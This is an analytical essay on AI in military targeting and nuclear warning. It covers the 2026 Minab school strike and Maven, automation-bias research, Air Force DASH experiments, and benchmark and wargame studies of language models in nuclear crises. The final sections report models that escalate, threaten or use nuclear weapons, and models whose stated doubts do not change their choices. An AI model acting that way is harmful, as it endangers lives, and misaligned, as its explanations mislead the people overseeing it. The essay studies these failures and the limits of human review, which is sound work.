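On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts the toll at more than 170.

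The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. Staff put it into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

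The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The reviews were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake.

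By 11 March a preliminary investigation had indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike, probably because of an intelligence error (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target. The Pentagon had still not released its own report in October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Most public knowledge of the investigation therefore comes from anonymous officials.

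### Which errors came from AI

The error began in the main database, which the analyst's correction never reached. Human checks then failed to catch it. Lack of time can explain only part of that failure, because the playground had been visible for about eight years and a few minutes with a recent satellite image would probably have revealed it.

No public evidence shows that an AI model misread a picture of the school or invented the target. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that Claude, the language model used with Maven, "does not directly create targets". According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. If so,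 human control over targeting did not prevent the strike on the school.

Accounts differ on how much the way people used AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti blamed human analysts and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

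These accounts are largely compatible. Some people left the record uncorrected, and others assumed that the software would catch the error. Albergotti's view of what AI would have done is harder to accept, because Maven had the site in its system and apparently didn't flag a problem. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Software could perhaps have caught the error at Minab if someone had built it to check for such errors.

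It is still unclear whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list or only relayed a choice people had already made. It is also unclear whether reviewers would have looked at recent images if they had trusted the software less. If so, Minab was partly a case of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine even when the available evidence shows it is wrong.

AI seems to have played a more direct part in a near miss at sea. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. If the account is right, this is a closer parallel to nuclear warning than Minab, because the software influenced what analysts thought another country was doing.

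There is also little evidence that AI has made targeting more careful overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, but Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm.

### Patriot in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988

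During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Operators were present both times. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery also lacked the equipment to communicate with the wider air-defence network, where someone might have recognised the aircraft.

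In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation described a narrower role for Aegis, which had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian fighter. In both accounts, the correct information was available on the ship.

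Always following the computer would have saved only the airliner, and always overruling it would have saved only the two jets. A human reviewer can prevent such errors only by recognizing which outputs to doubt, and neither crew had much time to do that. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner approached.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and AI under more controlled conditions in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), experiments that bring software developers and military crews together in Las Vegas. In the second, DASH 2, six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools. The organisers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality.

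The Air Force said that in DASH 1, held in the summer of 2025, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. More detailed figures for the next two experiments come from the Department of War's (the Defense Department's newer name) *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the military's DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

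| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best weapon for an identified target | Plan responses to problems that cross air, sea, space and cyberspace |
| People using traditional methods | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans valid |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans valid |

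The official account of DASH 2 describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI's plans were viable. Both statements can be true, since people's plans were not all valid either. Claude said the AI's errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A reviewer needs more expertise to catch errors like these than to catch absurd ones.

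The number of options makes review harder still. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At a minute each, one person would need five hours to read the options for a single problem. One company's tool gave valid recommendations 70 percent of the time, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. A commander needs only one good plan, but has to avoid choosing an invalid one.

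The 97 percent in DASH 3 is impressive but needs qualification. It is the score of the best tool, whose developers had reformatted all the briefing data so that their software could use it. The human participants were mostly trained for air operations, had an hour to solve problems outside their normal work, and used unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems, while the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports these conditions and adds that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

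DASH 3 was also a poor test of the weather errors Claude had described, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually.

The Air Force has continued the series. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions in a related experiment in May 2026, though analysis of the data continues. A member of the Space Force led a joint crew in a later DASH event, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

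DASH 2 and DASH 3 measured how well people and machines make plans. The published results don't include the share of bad AI plans that people caught, the figure that matters most for human review. The organisers could measure it by inserting known errors into the AI's plans and counting how many the crews found as the pace increased.

### What carries over to nuclear warning

The main failure at Minab could also happen in a warning centre. The site went through several stages of review, but extra stages add little when reviewers rely on the same wrong record. Warning crews caught the false data of 1979 and 1980 by checking other sensors. At Minab, the equivalent would have been to check the record against a recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019.

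Warning crews could also expect too much of their software, as some of Central Command's personnel did. An officer who knows that a program removes false tracks may assume that any track left on the screen has passed every relevant test. That assumption would be wrong if the program checks speed and altitude but has no information about a satellite's faults or a notice of a rocket launch.

In Iran, the United States used its faster targeting to strike more targets. A warning crew cannot choose how many alarms it receives, but a government could respond to faster software by shrinking the crew.

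Nuclear warning crews have far fewer cases to review, though. American duty officers discussed 78 possible threats in 1979, about one every five days, whereas the war in Iran produced more than 1,000 targets in a day. A warning centre can therefore turn all its staff to a single alarm. Petrov's hall held about 120 people, and eight minutes of their time comes to 960 person-minutes, although most of them were not there to judge the warning. A crew still has only minutes to decide, so extra reviewers help only if they can examine different evidence at the same time.

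Frequent use also lets people learn when software is unreliable. Probasco writes that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm became less accurate as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Warning crews can learn the same way from harmless launches and false tracks. But they have no real attacks to learn from, so conventional targeting offers the least guidance on the errors that would matter most.

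An error rate that an army might tolerate in a conventional campaign would be unacceptable in nuclear warning. If one target in 1,000 were wrong, the first day in Iran would have included about one wrong strike. At the same rate, a warning centre with the workload of 1979 would falsely report a nuclear attack about once every 13 years.

Finally, a doubtful target on land can often wait. Minab was a fixed site, and the pressure to strike it that day came from a plan to hit targets across Iran at once. A reviewer with doubts could have taken it off the list, and it could have been restored the next day if the doubts proved unfounded. But a warning crew that reports low confidence in an alarm has only minutes to find better evidence before the leadership may have to respond.

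## How people respond when a machine advises them

An officer can have the final say over a warning and still exercise little judgement. If a program has labelled an alarm as an attack, the officer may check the label against other evidence or simply pass it on, and the report that goes up the chain of command looks the same either way. Passing on a label that the available evidence contradicts would be automation bias, which may have played a part at Minab. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is right, is algorithm aversion. Either could lead a crew to confirm a false alarm or dismiss a real attack, depending on how the program had labelled the alarm.

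In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two forms of automation bias. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. They warn that knowledgeable users can make even obvious errors this way, so expertise is not a reliable defence.

### Long quiet watches

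*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. People are poor at monitoring. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* reports that trained lifeguards become significantly worse at detecting a drowning within 10 minutes of continuous watching, regardless of experience. In a study cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, people's detection of targets fell by 15 percent during half an hour of a monotonous task.

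American warning crews currently review about nine potential missile events an hour. If the Space Force's track-labelling software worked as well in service as it did in its trial, they would have fewer than two an hour to review. Crews could give each event more attention, but they would also spend more of the shift waiting.

A siren solves part of this problem, because the crew will hear it even if they weren't paying attention. But it won't sound for an attack that the software misses, and it doesn't show the crew what happened before it sounded. In 1983, an officer whose attention had drifted before the siren would have missed the day-night line that helped make Petrov doubt the alarm.

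### Fading skills

People may also get worse at a task that a machine usually helps them with. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before it came into routine use, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI was not necessarily the cause.

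A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. This trial deserves more weight because it was designed to test for a loss of skill. But it counted only the larger growths, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

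Warning officers get less practice than these doctors at the skill they would need. Petrov's crew checked the raw sensor picture for a rocket, but officers who had only ever seen a program's labels could not do this, because they would never have learned the skill in the first place.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Even an alert, practised person may judge the evidence differently after seeing a machine's answer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) includes such framing effects among the ways military decision-support systems may undermine judgement.

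Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

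A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers had a median detection rate of 71 percent for a set of cancers when they worked unaided, but only 39 percent when they used an AI system that had failed to mark those cancers. Both experiments were small and contained far more machine errors than real screening does, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it would be in practice. Part of the effect may have little to do with machines, because in another experiment the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

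Some evidence counts against letting software handle the clear cases and sending people the doubtful ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, including 76 it had answered wrongly. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped people on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully on those it had got wrong. When participants saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

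An officer in a warning centre who defers to a program may catch fewer of its errors. Suppose the program wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, and an officer working alone wrongly confirms one in 10. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. If the officer sees the program's answer first and adopts it half the time without checking, the figure rises to 5.5 in 1,000, even though the officer still approves every assessment.

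### Why disagreeing is harder

An officer who agrees with the machine rarely has to explain why. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, he would have justified his decision with the computer's readings. To reject the warning, he had to rely on a picture that showed no rocket and an argument about how wars begin.

Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Letting the computer's assessment stand can feel like inaction, though in a warning centre it may mean reporting a nuclear attack. They also point out that if procedures tell staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation rather than an individual's bias, so training the individual would not fix them.

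People may face pressure both to follow a machine's advice and to reject it. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one.

People also overrule machines too readily. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes research in which participants lost confidence in an AI after seeing it make an error, even though it had clearly outperformed people. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. A false nuclear alarm is a very visible error, so a crew might be least willing to believe a good system just after it raises one.

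### The reliability paradox

As a machine improves, it makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, though they still caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

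One explanation is that checking takes effort, and nearly all of that effort is wasted when the machine is nearly always right. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that keeping people checking consistently requires sharply higher pay as AI errors become rarer. Wandering attention may matter less here, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. Operators may be paying attention and may have reasonably concluded that the machine is probably right.

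The paradox does not usually make a better machine more dangerous. What matters is the number of errors that get past both the machine and the person:

uncaught errors = machine errors × share that people miss

If people catch half of a machine's errors, a new machine that makes a tenth as many is safer even if they catch none. But when people have been catching almost every error, as nuclear warning crews have so far, a more accurate machine can be less safe if they catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system gives 1,000 false alarms over its lifetime and crews catch 99 percent of them, so 10 get past. If a better system gives only 100, but crews trust it more and catch 80 percent, 20 get past.

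Petrov knew that his system was new and unreliable. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) warns that another officer, who simply trusted it, might have decided differently. Petrov might have too if the system had worked for ten years without a false alarm. He would still have had the missing rocket and the oddly small number of missiles as reasons for doubt, but they would have had to outweigh that record.

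That decade would be weaker evidence than it seems. Ten years is about 3,650 nights, and by the usual 95 percent standard, a system that ran that long without a false alarm could still have a false alarm rate as high as one in 1,200 nights. At that rate, on the illustrative numbers used earlier for a quiet night, an alarm would mean only about a 1 percent chance of attack. The system would have to run for more than 800 years without a false alarm before its record alone could show, by the same standard, that an alarm meant at least even odds of attack.

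### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues produced the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

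Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed trials of 10 or 7 seconds each, in which some features were partly or fully hidden.

In most trials, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or change it. The organisers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. In the other trials, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

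| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed it on advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it on advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
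| Followed wrong AI advice, as a predicted share of easier trials where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of the easier trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher switching rates, 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, and the paper does not explain why they differ from the lower figures. By either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers much less often than the public. They also followed wrong advice less than half as often, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in decision-support systems is better calibrated.

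They count the cadets' response to stated confidence in favour of this conclusion, since the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, while the public barely responded to the difference. In real life it makes sense to give more weight to a tested system. But in this experiment the organisers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. The cadets were responding to a description, much as an officer might respond when a computer rates the reliability of its own alert as "highest", which Petrov's did.

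The public scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing would give with only two possible answers, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could see that it was wrong. The statistical model still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, which is partial evidence against this explanation, though five practice trials measure skill only roughly. The cadets also had more background in AI, but that background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that teaching people about AI made the difference.

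The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier trials with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44 percent is 519). The advice would have been correct in about half of those, so rejecting correct advice in 44 percent of the total would mean rejecting it nearly nine times in ten. Most of these "rejections" were probably people keeping an answer that already agreed with the AI. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

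### The nine-country study

The public sample came from an earlier survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

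Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The curve fits that idea, but it shows how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. Someone who rarely changes an answer may judge advice well or may just be stubborn. There are also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

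People also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well during practice. A nuclear alarm is hard to interpret, and no officer has practised on a real attack, so both findings suggest that a warning crew would rely on the machine more.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (measured as Hedges' g). But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

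Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) shows that the result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams creating content gained, while the losses came in decision-making tasks, a category that includes judging a warning.

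Sánchez reports that in a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 percent on difficult diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Access to the more accurate model barely improved the physicians' scores, and the trial did not measure the reasons.

AI helped more in a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. They were looking for a rare signal in many images, and could check what the software had marked by looking at it. Labelling missile tracks is a reasonably comparable task. Judging why a rocket was launched is more like the physicians' cases, because checking the program's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently.

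The averages do not show that a machine should judge nuclear warnings alone. Nobody can measure how well people or machines recognise a real attack, so nobody can tell which is better at it. An average score is also a poor guide to rare errors, which matter most here. The most useful clue in Vaccaro and colleagues may be that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The findings also need some caution because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

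### How far the cadets' results carry over

Read optimistically, the West Point experiment suggests that military education can teach people when to trust a machine. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers some support, since warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in half of their cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

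The cadets were also students taking a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit. They matched shapes to a guide, and on the easier trials the answer was in front of them. A warning officer might have no guide, which would make the task harder. But the officer would have minutes instead of seconds and could telephone colleagues, which should make errors easier to catch.

The experiment's larger weakness is that the cadets received advice in almost every trial, and about half of it was wrong. They never spent months with a machine that was always right, so the experiment cannot show whether they would be subject to the reliability paradox. It also could not measure errors of omission, because they could change an answer only after receiving advice.

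### Testing people on rare alarms

A better experiment would use serving warning crews on full-length shifts, with their usual displays and telephones. The program's advice would be right for weeks or months, long enough for the crews to rely on it, and then wrong without notice. The organisers would randomly assign crews to work without the program, to see its answer at once, or to see it only after recording their own. They would also score the program alone, to find out whether the crews improved on its answers.

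The planted errors would have to include real attacks that the program labelled false and false alarms that it labelled real. Otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by dismissing every warning. The organisers would also have to count how often crews rejected correct advice. *EduPanel* (2026) did both in a study of AI ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

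Such a study would be slow. The organisers would need about 200 planted errors under each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between crews that catch 90 percent of the program's errors and crews that catch 80 percent. If each crew met one planted error every three months, 50 crews per arrangement would take a year. Planting errors more often would save time, but the crews would learn to expect them.

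The organisers also could not reproduce the stakes. Crews in a simulator know that no missiles are coming, and planting a convincing attack in the live system would risk repeating the scare of November 1979. It is unclear whether fear would make crews trust the machine more or less. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Such caution might protect a crew from a false alarm, but the crew of the *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, rejected correct information from its own computer.

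## How AI models behave when they judge a crisis

Large language models are the AI systems that could most plausibly reason about motives and politics, and researchers have tested them in simulated conflicts for several years. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that in wargames among invented nations, most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options.

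The models in those studies are long out of date. Two larger studies from 2026 used newer ones.

### 151 scenarios, five times each

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, built a set of 151 short scenarios. Two specialists in international relations wrote them, drawing on scholarship and records of past crises. In 76, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. The other 75 concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences to the text, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

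In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The options appeared in a new random order in each run, and none counted as correct.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent.

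Models that were cautious on one subject were not always cautious on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time. A developer therefore can't establish that a model is restrained in a crisis by showing that it is restrained in general.

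### The same question, a different answer

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options | Change in nuclear options after sentences about survival and a strategic strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | Not significant |
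| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | Not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | Not significant |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | +4.2 points |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | Not significant |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | +4.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | +8.3 points |

Some of this variation comes from the models' temperature setting. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves a good deal of chance in each answer. A lower setting would make a model give the same answer more often, but it would hide the model's uncertainty without removing it. The disagreement was also often mild. On 67 percent of escalation prompts, at least four runs gave the same answer, and only 11 percent drew both "no escalation" and a nuclear option from the same model.

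Even so, a single answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five on some prompt. A tester who asks once has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and a tester who asks five times still has a 33 percent chance. An officer who asks once during an alarm also sees only one answer, but may act on it. Running the model many times and showing the officer how the answers split would be better, because three answers out of five for "attack" is very different from five out of five.

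Consistent answers aren't necessarily right. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Which country is asking, and in what words

The country the models were advising affected their choices more than the wording did. On average across the models, they chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. Claude was the exception, choosing nuclear options more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

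This difference may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than prejudice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use as a matter of policy, and a model's advice to Pakistan may fit that policy. When Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those written for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the benchmark varied only the country receiving the advice. A warning crew would care more about whether a model interprets the same radar track differently depending on which country fired the missile. Some difference would be correct there too, since the prior probability of an attack differs by country, but these results can't show whether a model's difference is the right size.

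In the test of wording, some prompts included two extra sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these sentences, three models chose nuclear options significantly more often, as the table shows, and the other five showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly, by 5.4 points. The effect is hardly surprising, since the added sentences explicitly suggested the nuclear option, but a report written during a nuclear alarm would be full of such sentences.

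### Payne's 21 games

The benchmark's questions don't include an opponent who responds. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and disclosed the change only to that model.

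In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or displayed its nuclear forces, and in 95 percent of games both sides did. The use of nuclear weapons was also common.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons, share of games | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | 14% (two games) | 7% (one game) |
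| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

In GPT-5.2's two cases of all-out war, the model chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule escalated both choices to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

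GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its benchmark answers but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's study. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to use them. If the chance were 2 percent each turn, about 28 percent of 16-turn games (roughly the average length) would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the game itself, which had a winner and a loser, a rival who also escalated, and instructions that described the leader as tolerant of risk. Real crises share some of these features, but I wouldn't treat the 64 percent as a forecast.

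Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. The deadlines also limited only the number of turns, and a model had as long to think on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore did not test how well a model judges in seven minutes, but they do show that telling a model that time is running out can change its choices drastically.

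The models often described their own weaknesses accurately but went ahead anyway. GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might push its assessments "toward worst-case interpretations". Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. The Pentagon sensibly wants its new threat software to explain its reasoning, but an explanation that mentions doubt doesn't show that the doubt affected the answer.

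### The accidents in the game

The accident rule in Payne's simulation comes closest to testing context judgement. A model saw its rival do something violent and had to work out whether the rival had meant it. Payne reports that the models could not tell accidents from deliberate escalation. They had little chance to, since they saw only the action and could not check a second sensor or telephone anyone, and a person under the same limits might have done no better.

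One case resembles the danger Hart and Goldwater raised in 1980, that a real attack could follow a run of false signals. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. This was the game in which an accident turned GPT-5.2's final warning into all-out war. Payne treats the case as a failure to act on a danger Gemini had identified, but the forecast was close to what GPT-5.2 intended, although it was badly wrong about the outcome. A warning officer could make the same mistake by reasoning well about an enemy's motives when the enemy has launched by accident.

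### Choosing an action is not judging an alarm

Both studies concern what a country should do, whereas a warning officer has to judge whether the missiles exist and, if they do, whether they are an attack. Neither study tests whether a model can recognise a false alarm from sensor reports. A brief search found no published test of that kind.

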